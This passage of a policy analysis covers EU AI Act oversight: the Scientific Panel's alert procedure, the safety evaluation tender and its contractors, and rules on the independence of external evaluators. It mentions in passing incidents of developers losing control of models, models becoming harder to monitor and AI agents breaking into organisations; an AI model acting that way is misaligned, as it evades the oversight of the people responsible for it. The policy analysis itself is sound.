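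The two-week deadline is flexible, because the Office can ask the panel for more information and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The implementing regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

The Office does not have to act on an alert from the panel. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 only permits the Commission to use its powers. The implementing regulation requires the Office to give reasons for refusing to request documents for the panel, but not for closing an alert. The public might not hear about an alert either, because the rule requiring the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, does not mention alerts. If an alert became public, however, the Office would find it hard to explain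 why it had ignored a warning from more than half of its own experts.

### An invented case

Suppose a company called Norvane releases a model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. This is below the Act's threshold of 10^25, so there is no presumption of systemic risk. On 1 February, a panel member who studies cyberattacks connects the model to free agent software and tests it on a replica of a hospital's network with 12 computers. The model gains control of 9 of them. The best models in the systemic-risk category gain control of 10.

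Two colleagues on the panel repeat the test and get similar results. All three suspect that the model meets the conditions in Article 51 despite its modest training compute, and decide to prepare an alert. On 15 February, after consulting the chair, the Commission appoints the first member as rapporteur and the other two as contributors.

They want to know what Norvane's own tests found. On 22 February, 23 members authorise a request for the documents, three more than necessary. The AI Office agrees on 8 March, the last day of its two-week deadline, and the Commission gives Norvane four weeks to reply. The documents arrive on 5 April. They show that Norvane tested the model without any agent software, and that the model took over only two computers. Norvane probably underestimated the model because it made too little effort to bring out the model's best performance.

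The rapporteur drafts the alert and describes the problem in general terms to the 57 members who cannot read Norvane's documents. On 26 April the panel votes, with 34 members in favour, 15 against and 11 absent. The alert passes because 34 is a majority of all 60 members. A vote of 30 to 5 would have failed, since 30 is only half of the panel.

The AI Office receives the alert the same day. On 3 May it asks whether the result also holds for an updated version that Norvane has just released. The panel sends new results on 10 May, which completes the alert, and the Office now has until 24 May to decide.

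It could close the alert, perhaps because a single replica network is weak evidence. In this case it finds the alert convincing, informs the AI Board and asks the Commission to begin designating the model as one with systemic risk. Designation would allow the AI Office to investigate the model's systemic risks without first requesting information, and Norvane would take on the duties in Article 55.

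Getting Norvane's documents took six of the sixteen weeks since the first test. The panel could have voted in February using only its members' own results. Its case would have been weaker, but acting quickly may matter more than having a complete file if a dangerous model is already on sale.

### What the panel has done so far

The panel held a special meeting with Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on 9 October 2026. It discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing), and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. According to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Virkkunen told Reuters the same day that the panel's recommendations would inform the guidance regulators give companies on evaluating their models,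 including how long an assessment should take.

After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the panel's clearest effect on enforcement so far, although the Commission has not disclosed which questions came from the panel. The October discussion may have shaped one of them, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission also asked the companies about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

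On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needs scientific advice, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. According to the European Commission, the panel spent the afternoon working out the scope of its initial work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
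- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Almost six months after its appointment, and nearly four months after enforcement began, the Scientific Panel was still deciding what most of its work would be. That is slow, but not surprising for 60 part-time experts of 37 nationalities. There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert, but this does not mean much yet. The AI Office was already questioning the two companies behind the best-known incidents, so an alert about their models would have added little.

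### What the forum has done so far

The forum first met on 19 June 2026 and again on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. At the November meeting it adopted its rules of procedure and elected its co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese software company Starkdata, represents the commercial ones. These steps filled two of the gaps that ECNL had pointed out in July, but the Commission's account does not describe how members will vote.

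The AI Office also presented subjects on which it might want advice. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners, or AI agents. Both subjects suit a body of this kind because a company that sells an AI agent and a charity that helps its users can describe problems that a laboratory test would miss. Agents also matter to the panel's work on cyber risk and loss of control, so the two bodies may advise the Office on different aspects of the same products.

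The panel and the forum have begun to talk to each other. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, spoke at the forum's November meeting. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera explained their bodies' work to the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). As of early December, there is no public sign that the forum has issued a formal opinion.

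### The Network of Evaluators

Before either body had members, the AI Office sought outside advice on testing from a looser group, the Network of Evaluators. The Act does not mention the network or give it any powers. It brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies to improve methods for evaluating GPAI models, according to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*. The network grew out of a workshop that more than 70 organisations attended in December 2024.

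The AI Office arranged a second workshop in Brussels for 28 April 2025 and ran it like an academic conference. Organisations used a survey or OpenReview, a website where researchers review one another's papers, to submit evaluations they had carried out. Before the workshop, independent reviewers were to judge the submissions against the Office's draft criteria for a good systemic risk evaluation. At the workshop, participants would discuss the criteria. The exercise could show where existing evaluations fell short and where the criteria were impractical.

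In *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had told members of the European Parliament that the peer reviews would inform an implementing act on model evaluations. This act was probably an early stage of the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in 2026. The Commission had no plans for further workshops then. Bertuzzi also noted that peer review might add to AI companies' worries about confidentiality.

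Those worries are understandable, since a detailed evaluation can reveal how to get past a model's safeguards, and some of the network's members may compete with the company whose model was evaluated. Sharing evaluations with Scientific Panel members is safer because they sign confidentiality declarations and cannot work for a provider. But the independence rule also excludes the companies' own testers, who often know the most about how a particular model behaves. The network gave the AI Office a way to hear from them.

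## How does the Commission hire outside evaluators?

The Commission can ask for advice, but it can also buy expertise through public tenders, in which it describes the work, invites bids and signs a contract with the winner. The clearest example so far is the tender "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032).

The Commission announced the tender in spring 2025 with a budget of €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission divided the work into six lots, each a separate contract. The call was open by July, with bids due on 25 August and funding from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The first contractors started work in January 2026.

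The contractors help the AI Office monitor providers, evaluate models and decide what changes to ask for. They have no powers of their own, so if a contractor finds that a model can plan a cyberattack, the Commission decides what to do.

### Who won

Most of what is publicly known about the awards comes from the winners. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads lot 1, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) names as partners SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN weapons, and Equistamp for test engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on lot 4, on harmful manipulation, where it does red-teaming (adversarial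 testing).

Technopolis Group, a public policy consultancy, appears to lead lot 5, which covers sociotechnical risks. These are harms that build up across a society, such as discrimination or damage to democratic processes. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists the firm's collaborators as TNO, a Dutch research organisation, along with Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

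Much later, on 5 November 2026, Capgemini (2026), a large French consultancy, announced that the Commission had chosen it to lead a consortium on AI safety and cyber risks. Its partners are Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). This is probably lot 2, since the tasks match it closely.

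The winners of lots 3 and 6 and the leader of lot 4 are harder to identify.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Leader | Partners and subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | Probably Capgemini | Wavestone, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not identified | Not identified |
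| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Not identified | FAR.AI, for red-teaming |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not identified | Not identified |

The values are the Commission's budget for each lot, and a winner may have bid less.

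### What the contractors deliver

The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists similar tasks for each of the five lots on specific risks. The contractor and the AI Office first hold workshops to build a risk model, which breaks a possible disaster into steps and estimates how likely each step is to succeed.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose a novice who wants to make a biological weapon must complete four steps, and the chances of success at each are 50, 20, 10 and 20 percent. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent. If an AI model gives good laboratory instruction and raises the chance of success at the third step from 10 to 40 percent, the overall chance becomes 0.8 percent, four times as high.

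The workshops should also produce scenarios and thresholds. A scenario describes one path to harm in detail, including who the attacker is and what they already know. A threshold is the test result at which the AI Office should start to worry. If the Office decided in this example that doubling the overall chance was unacceptable, the threshold would be a 20 percent success rate at the third step with the model's help. The contractor would then know which step to test and what result to look for.

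The original estimates come largely from expert judgment, because hardly anyone has data on how often novices fail to make biological weapons. A threshold based on those estimates is no more reliable than they are. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand is still useful, because an order to reduce a systemic risk would be easier to challenge if the Commission had picked the threshold after seeing the result.

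The contractor then develops new tests that are private to the Commission and "onboards" existing public ones, which means working out which scenario each test is relevant to and what score would be worrying. SecureBio (2026) plans to do both in lot 1. It will bring in its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory problems, and write custom tests for threats that existing ones miss. It will also give tests to human experts, because a model's score of 40 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how a virologist would score.

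Each contractor also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, so that two people assessing the same model would follow the same steps. This could reduce the variation in scores caused by small differences in method.

The remaining tasks continue throughout the contract. The AI Office can order complex evaluations, including red-teaming and human uplift studies, when it needs them. Contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways to get the best performance from a model.

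Lot 6 supports the other five. It pays for software, help with cloud computing and a method for running many kinds of test, especially tests of AI agents. An agent needs something to act on, such as a simulated office network or a web browser, and building a separate one for each lot would be wasteful.

Woollacott suggests that the cyber programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before the most capable models go on sale. Only new legislation could make these audits compulsory, but the contract could supply the tests for them.

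### What €9 million buys

Lots 1 and 5 last three years. If the others do too, the Commission is spending about €3 million a year on all six combined. The table below converts this into staff numbers, assuming that one specialist costs €200,000 a year including overheads and that the contractors spend the whole budget on staff.

| Lot | Budget per year | Full-time specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €600,000 | 3 |
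| 2. Cyberattacks | €667,000 | 3.3 |
| 3. Loss of control | €600,000 | 3 |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €400,000 | 2 |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €400,000 | 2 |
| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €360,000 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **€3.03 million** | **15** |

In total, the tender would pay for 20 people at €150,000 each, or 10 at €300,000, which may be closer to what a consultancy charges for a senior engineer. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 staff, so the tender adds roughly a third to its capacity. The addition is useful but spread thinly, with six organisations sharing the work of about three people in lot 1.

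In practice the contractors probably use more people for shorter periods. One of the better reasons to contract out this work is that the Commission may want a toxicologist for two weeks and a nuclear engineer for three days, which wouldn't justify employing either full-time.

The on-demand tasks could exhaust the budget. If the AI Office asked for an uplift study in which 60 novices each spent ten days on laboratory tasks for €200 a day, the participants alone would cost €120,000. That is a fifth of lot 1's annual budget, not counting the laboratory, the supervisors or the analysis. At that rate, the Office could afford perhaps one or two serious uplift studies over the life of the contract, so it would have to choose carefully which models to test.

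### Price against quality

EU procurement rules let the Commission either take the lowest price or weigh price against quality. For specialist work it normally weighs them, often with a formula like this one:

Score = (quality weight × quality mark) + (price weight × 100 × lowest price ÷ price of this bid)

The weights given to quality and price can decide which bidder wins. Suppose one bidder for lot 1 scores 85 out of 100 for quality and asks for €1.7 million, while a rival scores 70 and asks for €1.3 million. If quality counts for 70 percent and price for 30, the higher-quality bidder wins by 82.4 to 79. If they count equally, the cheaper bidder wins by 85 to 80.7.

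There is a strong case for giving quality most of the weight for tests of dangerous capabilities. A poor test may miss what a model can do and make a dangerous model look safe, and the AI Office might not notice. That error would matter far more than the €400,000 saved.

Quality is hard to judge from a written proposal, though. Large consultancies bid often and know what the Commission wants to read, while a small research group may know far more about AI but have never filled in the forms. To hire well, the Commission therefore needs staff who already know enough about AI to tell a good evaluation plan from a well-presented one.

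Consortia are one way around this problem, because a firm used to public contracts can handle the administration while specialists do the testing. Among the known results, a specialist non-profit leads lot 1, and consultancies appear to lead lots 2 and 5 with laboratories or academics as partners. It's too early to tell which arrangement produces better tests.

### Bidders from outside the EU

FAR.AI and SecureBio are American, and GovAI and the University of Oxford are British. The Commission evidently decided that it needed them, or at least had no good reason to exclude them. EU institutions generally open their tenders to bidders from countries that have a procurement agreement with the EU, though some programmes can restrict participation on security grounds.

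In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission acknowledged that most of the leading outside organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. A rule admitting only European organisations would have excluded both the leader of lot 1 and its main biology specialist.

But relying on foreign evaluators has risks. The tests concern weapons and cyberattacks, so another government might restrict what its experts can share, particularly during a trade dispute. Some of the most sensitive work also builds skills and infrastructure outside the EU. The European Commission now says it is urgent to have some of this expertise within the EU, and plans to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027.

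A sensible compromise would be to accept foreign specialists but require them to keep the tests and results on computers in the EU and to train AI Office staff to run the tests. The Commission would still depend on foreign suppliers, but it would do less damage if one had to withdraw.

### Who owns the tests, and who sees them

The Commission wants private tests because a model can learn the answers to public ones. Once questions are online, they may end up in the data a company uses to train its next model, even if nobody intends to cheat. The model's score then rises without any change in what it can do. The AI Office can also compare private test results with those that providers report for their own models.

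The Commission's standard service contracts normally give the EU ownership of what a contractor creates under the contract, while the contractor keeps its rights to anything that existed before. Under these terms, the Commission would own the custom tests SecureBio makes for it, and SecureBio would keep the Virology Capabilities Test and license it to the Commission. Ownership matters most when the contract ends, because the Commission could then give the tests it owns to a new supplier.

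Outside scientists can't check a private test for mistakes. El Filali and Bedar's warnings about ambiguous tasks and broken test environments apply to private tests as much as to any others. The AI Office could reduce the risk of undetected mistakes by asking members of the Scientific Panel, who are bound by confidentiality, to review the tests.

A test may not stay secret once the Commission relies on it. If the Commission bases a fine on a test result, the provider's outside lawyers and experts would need to see at least some of the questions to challenge that result. The AI Office should probably hold several versions of each important test and retire any version it has used in a case.

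### Contractors that also work for AI companies

Few people can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and the Commission and AI companies both want to hire them. A contractor could therefore test a company's model for the Commission and, a few months later, test it for the company.

This causes two problems. The contractor might go easy on a company that is a customer or that it hopes to win as one. Large consultancies face this temptation as well as small evaluators, since they may earn far more from helping businesses install AI products than from the AI Office. The contractor might also pass on knowledge, perhaps unintentionally. Someone who has written the Commission's private test on nerve agents will still know what is in it when a provider asks for help preparing a model for release.

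EU procurement rules allow the Commission to reject a bidder whose other interests could harm its work, and contractors normally have to report any conflict of interest that arises later. A total ban on working for providers would be simpler but would probably deter the most capable bidders, since the €600,000 a year for lot 1 cannot support six organisations.

A narrower rule seems more workable. The contractor could list all its work for providers, keep the people who write private tests away from those clients, and hand the work to another team whenever the AI Office wants to assess a client's model. This is easier for a big consultancy than for a non-profit with a handful of biologists. A contractor the Commission appointed for a formal evaluation would also undergo the independence check for such experts.

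The European Commission's AI Office has published a separate report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from its workshop on evaluators that providers engage. Any standard from that work would be an obvious starting point for future tenders too.

### Months of tendering, weeks of AI progress

Work on lot 5 started about four months after the deadline for bids and eight or nine months after the first announcement. That is quite normal for a public contract of this size, but the models the Commission had in mind when it planned the tender were already old by the time the contractors began.

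Judging by the announcement date, the cyber contract took even longer. Capgemini announced it more than 14 months after bids closed and three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, though the company may have signed it well before then. If it did not, the AI Office had no cyber contractor from this tender in the summer of 2026, when it had to respond to AI agents breaking into outside organisations.

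The contracts allow for change. The AI Office should receive regular briefings on new models and techniques, and it can order a new evaluation without another tender. A well-designed test can also be reused on future models. For example, a simulated hospital network is as useful for testing next year's model as this year's, at least until all models can take over the network and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

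The Commission would find it harder to respond to a risk that none of the lots covers. Procurement rules limit how far it can change a contract after signing it, because losing bidders could complain that they had competed for different work. A major new task might need a new tender, which could take most of another year.

### How Britain and the United States buy similar work

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, also buys tests, although its technical staff run their own. Its parent ministry, DSIT, published a notice titled *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, seeking suppliers to help the Institute's team develop and run chemical and biological tests. One task was to calibrate automated graders, which are programs that mark a model's answers.

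The closest match to lot 1 is a contract to measure language models' abilities in chemistry. The consultancy Deloitte won it in February 2025 for £950,000 (about €1.1 million) against two other bidders, according to *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)*, a notice on Find Tender, the British government's procurement site. The EU has €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, and expects workshops, briefings and model assessments as well as tests. The two contracts differ too much for a strict comparison, but the EU's budget looks small for the work it covers.

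Britain has also bought evaluations faster. In October 2024 it awarded a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations and research on jailbreaks, according to Contracts Finder (2025), another government procurement site. The purpose was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". Britain used a purchasing system already in place, and work began on the day of the award. The contract ended in March 2025. It was worth about €2.8 million for just over five months, which is roughly twice the monthly rate of the whole EU tender if the sum includes the money for the evaluations themselves.

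The fastest way to hire an evaluator is to award the contract without competition. According to Find a Tender, the British government did this in January 2024 with FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, on the grounds that no one else could provide the service for technical reasons. EU rules allow direct awards on similar grounds. A direct award saves months, but without rival bids a government has little idea whether the price is fair, and it can easily favour suppliers it already knows.

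Competition works better in some fields than in others. Eighteen organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid to be the Institute's research partner for tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won that contract in July 2025. The chemistry work drew only three bids, which gave the buyer much less choice. Two contracts are weak evidence, but more firms may well be able to test models for hacking capabilities than for chemical weapons capabilities.

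The EU and the US government share a supplier, SecureBio. The company describes its part in lot 1 as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Sharing a supplier makes it easier to compare EU and US results, and the EU benefits from experience that the American contract helped to pay for. But if SecureBio overlooks a way of misusing biology, the EU and the US may both miss it. SecureBio also has to keep the Commission's private tests from CAISI unless the EU and the US agree to share them.

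The Commission could use the British method of approving suppliers in advance. It would run one long competition to create a list of qualified evaluators for each risk, then hold short contests among them whenever it needed a particular test. EU procurement rules allow this. The AI Office would get results sooner and could compare two suppliers' work, though organisations founded after the list closed might have to wait for the next one.

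### When the contracts end

Technopolis is due to finish at the end of 2028, and lot 1 should end at around the same time. The Commission will keep the tests, procedures and templates, but the people who know why each threshold was chosen will move on to other work. The tests will also need constant maintenance, because some will become too easy for new models, and software for testing agents stops working when the programs around it change.

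The AI Office can keep more of this knowledge if its own staff run the tests alongside the contractors from the start. The joint workshops help, but staff who only watch contractors build a test may not be able to repair it.

To avoid a gap before the replacement contract, the Commission would have to announce the next tender by about spring 2028 if it takes as long as this one did for lot 5, or by mid-2027 if it takes as long as the cyber contract appears to have taken.

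Funding is also uncertain. The Digital Europe work programme is part of the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027, according to the European Commission (2026). Existing contracts can run past 2027 because the Commission has already committed the funds, but contracts to replace them would probably depend on the next budget. The European evaluation capacity planned for 2027 could take over some of the work. But it is also meant to test models for providers that follow the Code, so the Commission would again have to separate work for the regulator from work for the companies it regulates.

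## What makes an evaluator chosen by the company qualified and independent?

The Code of Practice lets a provider choose and pay the external evaluator that tests its model, but it sets conditions on who may do the work. The AI Office is developing a way to judge whether an evaluator meets them.

### When a provider needs an outside evaluator

A company that signs the Code must carry out a full systemic risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and again when certain later changes require it to update its Model Report. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. This duty appears to apply to each systemic risk separately. A company that brings in biologists to test whether a model can help with biological weapons would still need an external evaluator to test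 whether it can help with cyberattacks, though one organisation could do both if it had the expertise.

There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the safe reference model. The company must show three things about the risk in question:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
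- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin.
- It knows of no other difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could easily qualify, but a new flagship model normally would not, because companies release flagships when the new models score higher. The company can disregard a minor gain in capability only if the gain does not materially increase the risk.

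The reference model can be any model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore release a new model without external testing because it resembles an older one that was never externally tested. This gap should close on its own as newer models advance further beyond those of early 2025.

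*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter rule, under which an evaluation applies only to the version tested and evaluators reassess a model whenever its developer deploys an update. That would be safer but expensive, since companies update their models constantly and there are few evaluators. The Code's exception reserves evaluators' time for models that are likely to be more dangerous, as long as the AI Office checks the comparisons.

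The second exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. While the Code was still a draft, the European think tank interface recommended a very similar rule that would have made outside assessment the default and exempted a company only after a failed four-week search. The final text gives the 20 days as an example, not a minimum.

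This exception gives companies an incentive to offer poor terms, because they are then less likely to find an evaluator. For example, a company could advertise a biological evaluation that must take five days and pays very little. If nobody applied, the company could report that it had searched and failed. The AI Office would have good grounds to object, because the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and requires adequate resources for external evaluators. The company must also justify its use of either exception in the Model Report. But the Office would have to read the original call to notice the poor terms.

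The Code separately requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model after release, and to publish the criteria for selecting applicants. Evaluators apply on their own initiative, but the company still decides whom to admit.

### What the Code means by qualified

An adequately qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in testing models, and appropriate information security. If it needs to see commercially confidential information, it must also agree to protect that information.

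The Code also lists three indications that a tester has a suitable background: a PhD or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, having developed a published evaluation method that other researchers have reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The team as a whole should combine technical and subject knowledge, but no single member needs both. For example, a virologist could work with an engineer who tests language models.

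These criteria are loose, which is probably unavoidable in such a young field. They cover the evaluators' backgrounds more than the quality of their work. A better sign might be whether an evaluator has found problems that a company's own testers missed, but few evaluators have a long enough public record to show this.

The provider must explain in the Model Report why the evaluator it chose meets the qualification criteria. It must also describe the access and resources that the evaluator had, or arrange for the evaluator to give the AI Office this information directly. Direct reporting seems preferable, because an evaluator that had too little time is more likely to say so than the provider that set the deadline.

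### What the Code means by independent

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines independence in its glossary, separately from the three requirements for qualification. An "independent external" evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, with contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest.

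Because of this split, a provider could explain in detail why its evaluator is qualified but say little about other dealings between the two. The AI Office can ask about those dealings, but it first has to know that there is a reason to ask.

The definition excludes financial dependence but does not mention payment. If any fee counted as dependence, a company could use only evaluators that worked for free or had another source of money. The Code doesn't say what share of an evaluator's income can come from the company before the evaluator counts as dependent. For example, two evaluators might each earn €300,000 a year from the same company. The first has a total income of €6 million, so the company supplies 5 percent of it, and the evaluator is probably not dependent. The second has a total income of €500,000, so the company supplies 60 percent, and the evaluator is clearly dependent because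 it would have to dismiss staff if it lost the contract.

The share of income can also mislead, because the larger evaluator might hope for a €3 million contract from the provider next year, which could influence it more than the €300,000 it already has.

Control over what evaluators conclude is different from control over what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought control over publication, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

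### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office wants to make these judgments more consistent by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The Office had selected 20 organisations with experience of evaluating GPAI models or a strong record in AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part, according to the European Commission.

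Under the proposal, a qualified evaluator should have expertise in the risk and the skills to test a model for it, and an independent one should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked the Office to clarify parts of the scoring system and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Code gives the least guidance in these areas.

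Participants responded positively overall but raised concerns. The Office answered them at the workshop and in a report it published on 21 October. It described its answers as current views that may change as the field develops. The proposal is therefore best read as a sign of how the Office will interpret the Code, and providers do not yet have a fixed standard to meet.

Many of the participants presumably evaluate models for a living, so they were commenting on a system that may later be used to score them. The Office needed their knowledge, but it has good reason to treat their suggestions on financial independence with some caution.

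The Commission says the aim is to develop and communicate "(parts of) a system", which suggests that the Office may keep some of the scoring secret. Secrecy would make it harder for an evaluator to do only the minimum needed to pass. But it would also leave a provider unsure whether the Office would accept its choice of evaluator, and small evaluators unsure what to improve.

A scoring system also needs a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. The table shows two imaginary evaluators, scored from 0 to 10 on five criteria. The criteria and scores are invented and are not the AI Office's.

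| Criterion | Quillmere | Ostrava Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | 9 | 7 |
| Skill in testing models | 9 | 7 |
| Information security | 8 | 7 |
| Financial independence | 2 | 7 |
| Management independence | 8 | 7 |
| **Average** | **7.2** | **7.0** |

Quillmere has the higher average even though it gets most of its income from the provider. If the Office required a score of at least 5 on every criterion, Quillmere would fail and Ostrava Labs would pass. A minimum score seems the better rule for independence, because expertise does not reduce the temptation to please a client.

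However, a high minimum standard could leave some risks untested by outsiders. Very few organisations can test a model for risks such as help with nuclear weapons. If the AI Office rejected most of them, providers could use the Code's exception for those who search for a qualified evaluator and find none. An evaluator that isn't fully independent may be better than none if the AI Office knows about the conflict of interest and takes it into account when interpreting the results.

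interface wanted the AI Office to go further and accredit evaluators. Under such a scheme, the Office would approve an evaluator before any provider hired it. Providers would know in advance whom they could use, and the Office would not have to reject an evaluation that someone had already paid for.

### What AI companies want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, considers outside assessment a useful addition to a company's own work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three purposes: confirming the company's results, testing its safety claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff the company lacks.

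Suppose a company finds that its model completes 38 percent of a set of hacking tasks, just under the 40 percent at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. An outsider could check the result by running the same tasks again. They might find that a small change to the prompt raises the score to 45 percent, or that the scoring program marked correct answers as wrong. Another outsider could review only the method, asking whether the tasks measure real hacking or just skill at puzzles. This kind of review can reveal a badly designed test but cannot catch errors made while running it.

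An evaluator checking a company's claim by other methods would write its own tasks instead of using the company's. A company without nuclear specialists might also hire an outsider just to design a test for it. Independence matters less for this outsider, who resembles an ordinary supplier, and matters most for an evaluator who decides whether the company's claims are true.

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. This is reasonable, since employees know more about their model than an outside evaluator can learn in a month. But the Forum also lets developers decide when to bring in an outside evaluator and how deep the assessment should go, whereas the Code makes outside testing the default. The Code also requires external evaluators to carry out model evaluations, so a company that hired someone only to review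 its paperwork would probably not comply.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The group, which is unrelated to the Frontier Model Forum, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

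An evaluator using the AEF-1 standard fills in a checklist, which it can publish with its results. The standard requires that the provider did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, goes further on business ties. It says that AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations they embed, and that evaluators should refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. A large consultancy would find it hard to meet the condition on other business if it also helped companies install the provider's products. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic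 has partnered with one such firm, Accenture, to create an evaluation practice.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are themselves independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and in which staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assessed those companies.

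People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He then criticised the standard in a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). His main objections are these:

- **Recent jobs and job offers.** The checklist covers only people who work for the provider or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "no".
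- **Competitors.** AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling the evaluator.
- **Family and colleagues.** In his example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then evaluates the company. No question on the checklist would reveal this.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may soften its findings because it wants the company to invite it back.
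- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator can hold stakes in AI companies without the evaluator disclosing them.

The first objection is the strongest because the problem is so easy to fix. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also gives two real examples. An evaluator who worked on an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A contributor to another METR report, on OpenAI, had recently worked at OpenAI, and that report's checklist did not mention it.

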